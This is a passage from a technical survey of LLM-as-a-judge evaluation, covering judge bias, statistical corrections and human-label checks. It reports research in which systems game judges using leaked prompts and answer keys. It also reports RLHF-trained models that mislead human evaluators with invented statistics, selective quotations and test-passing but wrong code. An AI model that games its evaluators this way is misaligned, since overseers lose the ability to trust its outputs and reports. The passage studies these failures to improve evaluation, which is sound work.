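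The reversal probably overstates the bias, because the human side of the comparison is circular too. A list sorted by one set of human labels is bound to do well under those labels, and it would lose some of its lead under labels from a second panel. BM25, which uses no language model, gives a fairer comparison. Gemini's labels raised BM25's score by 0.206, about as much as they raised the scores of RankT5 (0.185) and the Gemini ranker (0.200). Only the rankings made from human labels did not score higher under Gemini's labels.

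There is better evidence that the judge favoured a ranker built on a model from its own family. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the ranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash significantly above a similar one built on FLAN-UL2 in both years. Under human labels, the two rankers did not differ significantly in either year, and the FLAN-UL2 ranker scored slightly higher in 2020.

The judge did not seem to prefer machine-written text. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for the sorted list fell from 0.883 to 0.868 on the 2019 queries and rose from 0.818 to 0.825 on the 2020 queries. Neither change was significant. As with Pan and colleagues' essays, a general preference for machine-written text doesn't explain the inflated scores.

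In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight existing re-rankers as judges. A re-ranker normally gives each passage a relevance score, so they converted its output into a yes/no label. On data from five years of the Deep Learning track, these judges agreed with people at least as well as UMBRELA did in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons. This supports Clarke and Dietz's view that a model's relevance label is essentially a ranking score.

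The same judges rated their own rankers highest, followed by others from the same family. The 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA, for example, ranked itself first and the 13-billion-parameter version second, and the larger model did the reverse. A judge rates its own ranker highest almost automatically, because the ranker sorts passages by the same score that determines the judge's labels. The high ratings for related models are more informative, because they came from judges whose leaderboards of past TREC runs often had a tau of 0.8 or more with the human ones. High agreement with human leaderboards on independent systems therefore does not guarantee that a judge will rate related models fairly.

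Two of the families, monoT5 and RankLLaMA, also rated each other well and placed a newer family, Rank1, much lower, sometimes close to plain BM25. Rank1 also scored lower on human labels, but those scores may underrate it because people had labelled only 71% to 88% of its top-ten passages, compared with about 95% or more for the other two families. Meng and colleagues suspect that many of its unlabelled passages were relevant.

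Circularity can enter through written answers as well as rankings. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes reports with citations and uses the judge's own prompts to discard sentences the judge would reject. In another version, they gave the system the judge's list of key facts to simulate one that guesses them all correctly. TREC's assessors had written that list without a model's help, as the answer key for marking the reports. The study found that systems could get near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation were leaked or predictable. A human-written answer key therefore protects an evaluation only while developers and their models can't predict its contents.

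### TREC in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 RAG track replaced short queries with longer descriptions of what a user wanted to know, and replaced the single judge with an ensemble that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen3 model. People labelled results for 22 of the 105 descriptions. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again report strong agreement between the leaderboards based on human and model labels.

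Agreement near the top was better than in 2024. The published NDCG@30 scores give a tau of about 0.81 among the top 20 runs by human labels, but only 0.51 among the top 10. The same two runs came first and second under both sets of labels. The ensemble's scores were mostly a little lower than the human ones, so there was no general inflation. A baseline that used a Qwen3 model for re-ranking came seventh on both leaderboards, even though another Qwen3 model was among the judges. Some of the improvement may be due to the new queries and different systems rather than the ensemble.

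Labels for individual passages were still unreliable. On a five-grade scale, the best set of model labels matched the human labels on only 34% of passages. This may not matter to a developer who wants to know which of two very different systems is better, but a ranker trained on those labels will be trained on their errors.

In 2026, the track used UMBRELA for part of its official scoring, counting a document as relevant if its grade was at least 2. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that also used UMBRELA grades, produced by two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-14B. The entry used these grades to help rank documents, then submitted only those that at least one of the two models had graded 2 or higher.

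If those grades had matched the official ones, nearly every submitted document would have counted as relevant, but only 45.5% did. One likely reason is that the entry's judges were too lenient. On earlier data, Ministral had graded 76% of pooled documents at 2 or higher, compared with 49% for GPT-5.5. Clarke and Dietz's simulation therefore describes the worst case, in which a system has the official grades. The Waterloo run used the official judge's model with a different prompt and gained a lot, while this entry used UMBRELA's method with other models and gained much less than it could have. These two entries suggest, but don't establish, that sharing a model is riskier than sharing a prompt.

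Automatic scoring can also be too low. The answers from Irankhah and colleagues' second system contained 46% of the vital facts according to human assessment, but only 8% according to automatic assessment.

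## Estimating the gap from a human-labelled subset

Automatic scores can be too high for one system and too low for another, so developers have to measure the gap on their own pipeline's outputs rather than take it from someone else's evaluation. Human labels for a random sample of a few hundred outputs are enough to reveal a large gap, but not a small one.

### Drawing and marking the sample

The developer runs the current checkpoint on a large set of questions and scores every output with the usual metric. A program picks some of these outputs at random, and people mark them right or wrong. The developer then compares each mark with the metric's score for the same output, and repeats the procedure at later checkpoints.

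The outputs must come from the current checkpoint because training changes which mistakes the model makes. They must also be chosen at random, because a sample of outputs that users complained about, or that were difficult for the judge, will give the wrong average gap. Even letting the first marks influence which outputs people mark next can invalidate the usual margins of error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for combining human and model labels assume a fixed sampling scheme, although some recent ones allow for adaptive choices. The people marking the outputs shouldn't see the model's verdict, because they may go along with it on close calls, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

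This example scales the 1,000-item one up to 10,000 outputs, and people mark 200 of them at each checkpoint. If each sample has exactly the same proportions as the full set, the comparison gives these counts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right by both the metric and people | 150 | 156 |
| Right by the metric only | 10 | 28 |
| Right by people only | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong by both | 20 | 14 |

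Only the two middle rows affect the gap. It is (10 − 20)/200, or −5 points, before training and (28 − 2)/200, or +13 points, afterwards. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 √(*v*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of labels and *v* is the variance of the item-by-item difference, which is +1, −1 or 0. With two possible answers, *v* equals the share of wrong entries in the key minus the square of the gap. After training that is 0.15 − 0.13², or 0.133, and the margin is about 5 points. The comparison also gives the developer 28 specific outputs in which to look for a pattern.

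### Two ways to correct the score

The same sample can correct the model-scored metric. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced under that name in 2023, subtracts the average error on the sample from the average score on everything:

corrected accuracy = M − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ).

M is the model-scored metric over all outputs, *f*ᵢ is the model's score for output *i* in the sample, and *y*ᵢ is the human mark for that output. In the example, 92% minus 13 points gives 79%, with a margin of about 5.1 points. The human marks alone would also give 79%, with a wider margin of 5.6 points.

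PPI improves on the human marks alone by correcting for chance differences between the sample and the full set. Suppose the 200 outputs happen to be harder than average, so that the student's model-scored accuracy is 90% on them, compared with 92% on the full set, and people mark 76% of them right. The human marks alone give an estimate of 76%, while PPI subtracts the 14-point gap between the two scores on the sample from 92% and gives 78%. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that, for averages, PPI is the same as the older "difference estimator" from survey sampling.

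A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the model's scores get:

corrected accuracy = *ȳ* + λ(M − *f̄*),

where *ȳ* and *f̄* are the average human mark and the average model score on the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. When the pool of scored outputs is very large, the best λ is the covariance between model scores and human marks divided by the variance of the model scores.

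The other main correction comes from epidemiology. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. Here the sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of right answers that the metric counts as right, and the specificity, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers that it counts as wrong. If θ is the true accuracy, the metric should come out at

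M = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀),

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate,

θ = (M + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the sample taken after training, *q*₁ is 156/158 and *q*₀ is 14/42. The estimate is again 79%, but its margin is about twice as wide. The table gives the 95% margins in percentage points, calculated from the standard large-sample formulas with λ at its best value.

| Method | Before training (accuracy 85%) | After training (accuracy 79%) |
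|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| PPI | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| PPI++ | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.9 | 10.4 |

Before training, ordinary PPI is worse than ignoring the metric, because the item-by-item difference varies more than the human marks do. PPI++ avoids this by reducing λ to 0.43. Rogan–Gladen does badly because it divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the example, J falls from 0.55 to 0.32 as the student learns the key's errors, so the correction loses precision at the stage when the developer needs it most.

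### Comparisons of the corrections

The ordering in the table is fairly general. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that for yes/no marks, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach. In the paper's simulations with 2,000 items, 20, 100 or 200 of them human-labelled, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

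Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using human votes on 41 to 49 comparisons and a model judge's verdicts on the rest. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. An interval 96 points wide rules out almost no win rates. The uncorrected judge was still worse, because for some rivals its intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

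The main argument for Rogan–Gladen is that it may tolerate an unrepresentative sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that it stays unbiased even when the human-marked set has a different share of right answers from the rest, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A developer can then mark more right outputs or more wrong ones, depending on which adds more to the uncertainty. This tolerance matters less in self-training, where the developer can draw a random sample of the current outputs. The condition is also a poor fit for a model in training. In the example, specificity falls from 67% to 33%, so error rates measured on an earlier checkpoint would be out of date.

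*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when a developer measures a judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another. The two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

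| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

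With shared error rates, the correction made both comparisons worse than no correction. In biology it put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference. The judge's J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, and Fiedler advises doubting every estimate when J is that low. A developer can easily compute J from the human-marked sample and report it alongside any corrected score.

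*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a comparison between two experimental conditions. The automatic scorer found a difference of 11.3 points, the correction reduced it to 3.2, and the study's main rater found 7.0. With 48 calibration items per condition, the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to tell which condition did better.

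PPI++ is the better default for a developer who can hand-label a fresh random sample at each checkpoint. Ordinary PPI is a reasonable substitute if its margin of error is no wider than that of the human labels alone.

### Very small samples

PPI++ uses the human marks twice, once to estimate accuracy and once to choose λ. With few marks, λ can be badly wrong. Mani and colleagues worked out the exact cost for a very large pool of scored outputs. If the scores and marks follow a normal distribution, PPI++ beats the human marks alone only when their correlation exceeds

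1/√(*n* − 2).

The correlation threshold is 0.24 with 20 marks, 0.14 with 50 and 0.07 with 200. The correlation in the example is about 0.48, well above all three, but yes/no marks don't follow a normal distribution, so the rule is only a guide.

The reported uncertainty can also be too small. When a developer uses the same human labels to choose λ and compute the margin, the usual formula always gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone, even if the estimate is less accurate. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals did. To fix this, they split the labels in half, choose λ on one half and estimate accuracy on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This keeps the estimate unbiased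 but raises the threshold for normal data to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels.

*Auto-Evaluation with Few Labels through Post-hoc Regression* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) reports the same problem when estimating how often language models refuse a request. PPI++ had about 30% less error than the human labels alone on one model's outputs, but up to 20% more on another's. Eyre and Madras suspect PPI++ fails when the automatic labels hardly vary, because λ has their variance in its denominator and a small denominator magnifies any error in the covariance. Adding a constant to the denominator, as in ridge regression, pulls λ towards zero. On the outputs where PPI++ failed, this gave about 10% less error than the human labels alone.

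Self-training creates these conditions because it pushes the metric towards 100%. After training in the example, only 8% of outputs fail to match the key. If people mark a sample of 20 outputs, there is a 19% chance that it contains no mismatches, in which case the developer learns nothing about how people would mark them. Even if the sample contained the average number of mismatches, the margin of error on the gap would be about 16 points.

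There is no agreed minimum number of human labels for estimating the gap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that does not report statistics on fewer than 15 human labels, a cutoff based loosely on simulations. Fifteen labels are enough to compute the statistics, but far too few to detect most gaps that would worry a developer.

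### Detecting a change

The reading of +13 after training shows that the metric overstates accuracy, but we need the reading from before training to tell whether the metric was already 13 points too high. It wasn't, since the earlier reading was −5 with a margin of 5.3. That reading can't be told apart from zero on its own, but the change between the two is 18 points with a margin of 7.3, nearly five standard errors from zero. A constant error in the human marks would cancel out of this change.

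For planning, a common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level. The number of labels needed is then about

*n* = 7.85 *v*/*g*²,

where *g* is the gap and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A comparison between two independent samples needs twice as many labels at each checkpoint, because both readings are uncertain. The table uses *v* = 0.15, for a key that is wrong on 15% of items.

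| Size of gap or change | Labels to tell one gap from zero | Labels at each of two checkpoints to detect a change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,940 | 5,890 |
| 5 points | 470 | 940 |
| 10 points | 120 | 240 |

Two samples of 200 labels can reliably detect a change of about 11 points. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many labels. The number of labels needed falls in proportion to the answer key's error rate, so if only 5% of its entries were wrong, about 980 labels would be enough to detect a gap of 2 points.

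Spreading the labels over more checkpoints shows when the gap began to grow but measures the total change less precisely. If the gap in the example grew steadily, the total change would be 3.4 standard errors with five samples of 80, compared with 4.8 with two samples of 200. A developer who tests many checkpoints also needs stronger evidence from each one. With ten tests, a threshold of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%.

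The developer has to test separately whether accuracy has fallen. In the example, accuracy falls by six points, but two independent samples of 200 human marks measure that change with a margin of error of 7.5 points. These samples would be enough to show that the model-scored metric has diverged from human-grounded accuracy, but not that accuracy has fallen.

Reusing the same 200 questions at both checkpoints, with people marking the new answers, can make a change in accuracy easier to detect. Most answers stay right or stay wrong, so much of the sampling noise cancels. In the example, if no more answers changed than the totals require, the margin on the change in accuracy falls from 7.5 to 4.7 points, which is small enough to detect the decline. But the margin on the change in the gap rises from 7.3 to 7.9 points. When the student switches from rejecting a wrong entry in the key to copying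 it, that item's contribution to the gap goes from −1 to +1, and these large changes add more noise than reusing the questions removes.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, study the same choice for translation systems. They prove that either design can be more precise, depending on how the scores vary together, and find that scoring both systems on the same texts was generally better on six WMT datasets. They also point out that a metric can be useful even if it is negatively correlated with human judgement. In the example, the student starts to match the key on 120 of every 1,000 items, and 90 of those go from right to wrong, so a rise in an item's score suggests that its answer has got worse. The best λ for the change in accuracy is about −0.5, and using it cuts the margin from 4.7 to 4.2 points.

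### Breaking the gap down

The gap can be much larger in part of the data than it is on average. Suppose a fifth of the questions in the example are hard, and 120 of the key's 150 errors are on them. If the student copies 117 of those 120 errors and 23 of the other 30, the overall gap is still 13 points, but it is 57 points on the hard questions and 2 on the rest. The developer would do better to drop the hard questions from training, or get reference answers for them, than to distrust the whole key.

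A random sample of 200 questions would include about 40 hard ones, enough to estimate their gap to within about 16 points. If the developer can identify hard questions in advance, for example by how much the original model's samples disagreed, sampling hard and other questions separately also makes the overall estimate more precise. Marking 40 hard questions and 160 others, then weighting each group's gap by its share of the full set, reduces the overall margin from 5.1 to 4.0 points. Marking 81 hard questions and 119 others reduces it to 3.6, about as much as doubling a simple random sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly estimates the judge's error rates separately for different regions of the outputs, because uneven judge performance can bias an evaluation or make it unstable.

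The same applies to topics, since a key may be reliable in algebra and poor in geometry. Model confidence also matters, because majority-vote training can leave a model giving the same wrong answer in nearly every sample. If the human labels show that most of the gap comes from high-confidence outputs, discarding low-confidence ones won't reduce it much.

Errors at different confidence levels can also cancel. Suppose a judge assigns a 90% probability to people preferring the longer answer on one set of answer pairs, and they prefer it 70% of the time. On another set of the same size, it assigns 60%, and they prefer the longer answer 80% of the time. The average error is zero, but the judge is off by 20 points on both sets. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring a model's confidence to match the observed rate, within a small tolerance, at every confidence level in each of a collection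 of groups.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to judges that compare two answers. It defines a judge's bias on a group, such as pairs in which one answer is longer, as the largest average error in any confidence band. The method, CallM, uses human-labelled comparisons to adjust the judge's confidence, based on its original scores and a numerical representation of the text. It can reduce biases that nobody has listed if the representation captures the pattern of errors. But the paper proves that a judge can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be biased on a group that the representation misses. Adding membership in a known group as an input removes that source of error. On five sets of human preferences, CallM reduced errors on both listed and unlisted groups and improved the judge's overall predictions.

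Estimating the gap for more groups requires more labels. Splitting 200 labels across five topics and four confidence bands leaves ten in each cell, with margins of error of more than 20 percentage points. A developer with a small budget should choose a few groups before looking at the labels, then collect more where a gap appears.

### How many labels a judge can save

Model scores reduce the number of human marks needed, but usually not by much. With a very large pool of scored outputs, PPI++ multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's scores and the human marks. With model scores, n human marks therefore give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) human marks alone. In the example, ρ² is 0.23 after training, so 200 marks give the same precision as about 260 alone.

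*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for yes/no marks no unbiased method using the same random samples can do better. It also proves that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can therefore at most double the effective number of human marks, however many outputs it scores.

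For example, if a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge also makes 50 mistakes, the best case is that the judge flags as wrong all 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones. Half its flags are false alarms, so ρ² is 0.47 and each human mark is worth 1.9 marks used without the judge. The gain is smaller if some of the judge's 50 mistakes are instead wrong answers that it accepts.

The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, each human mark can be worth up to 2/ε. In the running example, the key and the student are equally accurate before training, so the limit is 2. After training, the key makes 150 mistakes and the student makes 210, which raises the limit to 2.8. The theorem gives only an upper bound, and the actual value is about 1.3 both before and after training.

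Dorner and colleagues found similar shortfalls on real benchmarks, using models that are now old. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best possible factor was often well below 2 and exceeded 2 only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts choosing between two answers, the factor sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped somewhat.

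High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed, or even that the gap will be small. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves nearly everything will agree with people about 95% of the time but won't help find the wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate accuracy by up to 15 points. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding from raw judge scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

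The squared correlation is therefore a better guide. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that when comparing two systems, the share of human labels a metric saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and metric score differences. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when its squared correlation with human marks is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The judge in the example falls between these thresholds. Recent judges don't always reach 0.2. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68.3% of human preferences between chatbot answers. If both sets of preferences were evenly balanced, the squared correlation would be only about 0.13. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and using the judge's labels only in those cases.

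Even a very good judge needs enough unlabelled outputs to be useful. In tests on synthetic data, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that raising the judge's correlation with human labels from 0.1 to 0.9 narrowed the confidence interval from about 7.2 to 4.9 points. With unlimited unlabelled outputs, a correlation of 0.9 would have more than halved the interval.

Larger savings in human labels are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Sampling by group can also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that for the strongest models, adding a judge to a grouped sample rarely beat doubling the number of human labels.

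## When the human-labelled check misleads

The estimates so far assume that people label a fresh random sample correctly and without help from the model. Developers often drop one of these conditions so they need fewer labels, and the resulting error can be larger than the gap they are trying to measure.

### Corrections from an earlier checkpoint

Suppose the developer in the 1,000-item example measures the metric's error rates once, before training, and keeps using them. The metric's sensitivity is then 0.88 (750 of the 850 right answers) and its specificity is 0.67 (100 of the 150 wrong ones). After training the score is 92%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

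(0.92 + 0.67 − 1)/(0.67 + 0.88 − 1) = 1.07,

or an accuracy of 107%. The true figure is 79%, because sensitivity is now 0.99 and specificity 0.33. PPI does badly too. Subtracting the old gap of −5 points from 92% gives 97%. The old human marks, with no correction at all, give 85%, which is the closest of the three.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate remains valid on new data only if the judge's error rates stay fixed. In the example, the error rates change even though the key does not, because the student learns to give wrong answers that the key accepts. Lee and colleagues consider fixed error rates realistic because developers normally keep the same judge and prompt. Their simulation couldn't reveal this problem, since it held the error rates constant while varying the share of right answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%.

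They acknowledge that response length or style may affect the error rates, and suggest estimating separate rates for, say, short and long responses. This helps if the developer knows which feature matters. In the example, the feature that matters is whether the key's entry is wrong, which the developer doesn't know.

A corrected accuracy of 107% is an obvious warning. Under the old rates, a student that answered everything correctly would score only 88%, so a score well above that means the rates have changed. Software can hide this warning. Lee and colleagues' formula cuts off confidence intervals at 0 and 100%, so with 200 old labels and 10,000 scored outputs, the interval would be 98.6% to 100%. A score of 87% would give no warning even without the cutoff, because the corrected accuracy would be a believable 98%.

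The remedy is to mark outputs from the current checkpoint. This takes little work if people have recorded the right answer to each question instead of marking particular outputs, because a program can then mark any later checkpoint's outputs against those answers. It is tempting to repeat this check many times.

### Reusing the human sample

Suppose a developer compares 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 80%, using 200 human marks for each. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the highest of 20 independent scores will be about five points too high on average, and the developer will pick a checkpoint that seems to be 85% accurate. If all 20 answer the same 200 questions, their scores are correlated and the overestimate is smaller but still present. Further rounds of tuning add to it, because each new setting builds on choices that happened to suit those 200 questions.

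Picking the highest reading is still sensible, but reporting it as the checkpoint's accuracy is a mistake, because 200 fresh marks would give 80% on average. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* used held-out DAPO problems to choose a stopping point and other test sets to measure accuracy. Dietz and colleagues recommend regular fresh labels for public search evaluations, where a drop in performance on new topics would suggest overfitting or memorisation. They also want a trusted organisation to keep some topics hidden.

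If fresh labels are too expensive, a developer can limit how much each test reveals about the old ones. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2015, called the reusable holdout. The developer splits the human-labelled items into a working set, which they can inspect, and a holdout that only a program may read. For each checkpoint, the program compares accuracy on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the working-set figure, so the developer learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added and counts this disclosure against a fixed limit. The same holdout can therefore check many checkpoints, as long as few of them overfit the working set.

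The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so entrants can't climb the leaderboard by collecting small lucky gains. If the best score is 80% and the margin is three points, the Ladder reports 80% both for an entry that scores 74% and for one that scores 81%.

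Neither method works well with only a few hundred labels. With 200 labels in each set, accuracy on the working set and the holdout can easily differ by eight points through chance. A threshold high enough to ignore such differences would also miss the six-point fall in the example. The Ladder's error bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many. With so few labels, a developer is better off buying fresh ones for the final choice.

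### Annotators who see the model's answer

New human labels don't help if the annotators rely on the model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this influence in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people decided which of 20 themes applied to each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without suggestions, while others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested.

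The crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked alone and by 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions, whether or not they knew the suggestions came from an AI. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases, but its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because the human labels used to score it had changed. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from four to 19. Annotators took 54 seconds per item alone and 66 to 79 seconds with the suggestions, although they spent some of the extra time rating them.

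These themes are open to interpretation, and people working alone often disagreed about them. Some annotators may have changed their minds for good reasons, so the experiment measures influence rather than error.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled the errors and knew the correct answers. People caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's rules. Every participant saw the supposed AI figures, so the experiment can't separate the AI's influence from the task's difficulty.

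The study found that some obvious remedies are weak. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no real difference. When people had to supply the right figure each time they rejected one, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones, and accuracy hardly changed (68% against 66%). People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, which suggests that results depend on who does the checking as well as on the instructions.

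Even mild deference to the metric by human markers can reverse the conclusion of a check. Suppose the people marking the 200 outputs in the example see the metric's result for each output and accept it on half the items where they would otherwise have disagreed.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 79% | −6 points |
| Accuracy by deferential marks | 82.5% | 85.5% | +3 points |
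| True gap | −5 points | +13 points | +18 points |
| Gap by deferential marks | −2.5 points | +6.5 points | +9 points |

The developer would see half the divergence and conclude that the student had improved. Comparing two checkpoints would cancel a constant error but not this one, because people's deference to the metric changes their labels most where they would otherwise disagree with it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) checked an AI judge by showing 300 people its assessments and reasoning, then asking whether they agreed. The majority sided with the judge every time. The researchers concede that seeing the reasoning probably influenced people's answers, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judge is right.

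The best protection is to collect the human label first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text by the kind of person who might have said it, reveals the model's output only after annotators have made an initial judgement, and an expert then reviews the disagreements. The model's second opinion is still useful, because it caught some cases that people had overlooked, such as a complaint in Italian that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

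Dietz and colleagues suggest that if people must review model-written labels, some labels should contain planted errors, and annotators should be rewarded for finding them. An annotator who misses many planted errors is probably missing real ones. The planted errors need to resemble the real ones, because Beck and colleagues' results suggest that annotators could catch most garbled numbers and still miss most errors of principle.

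### Errors in independent human marks

People who never see the model's verdict still make mistakes. If they mislabel a random 10% of outputs in the example, measured accuracy is 78% before training and 73% after. The measured gap is then +2 points before training and +19 after, instead of −5 and +13. Both gaps are six or seven points too high, but the increase of 17 points is close to the true 18.

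Having two people mark the same outputs gives a rough estimate of their error rate. If each makes independent mistakes at a rate *e* on right/wrong marks, they will disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the items. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two researchers graded 235 answers to factual questions by fixed criteria and agreed on 95.7% of them, which implies an error rate of about 2% each. GPT-4o, the judge they were testing, agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%, so human disagreement explains only part of the judge's disagreement with them. A developer who reports the gap should report the human disagreement rate alongside it.

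People can agree on a label and all be wrong. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical rule, and only 21% of people accepted it. Two of them judging it independently would have had a 62% chance of both wrongly rejecting it. Detecting such an error requires comparing people's labels with expert marks on at least part of the sample.

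### Wrong answers that convince people

Training can also make human errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers typically train a reward model to imitate people's judgements and then optimise a language model against it. The tasks were to answer two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, arguing for each answer, and to write Python programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with up to three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with up to ten minutes for each.

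The models trained to answer questions used one of two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The models trained to write programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, a reward that imitated how people checked code in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
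|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose, but a developer who relied on these people's judgments would have seen approval rise with the reward and concluded that training was working. With the first reward, people judging the trained model were less accurate than chance.

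The trained models' work had become harder to check. They backed wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and they wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people thought of. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and had errors that were easier to spot. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 for the original model's) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

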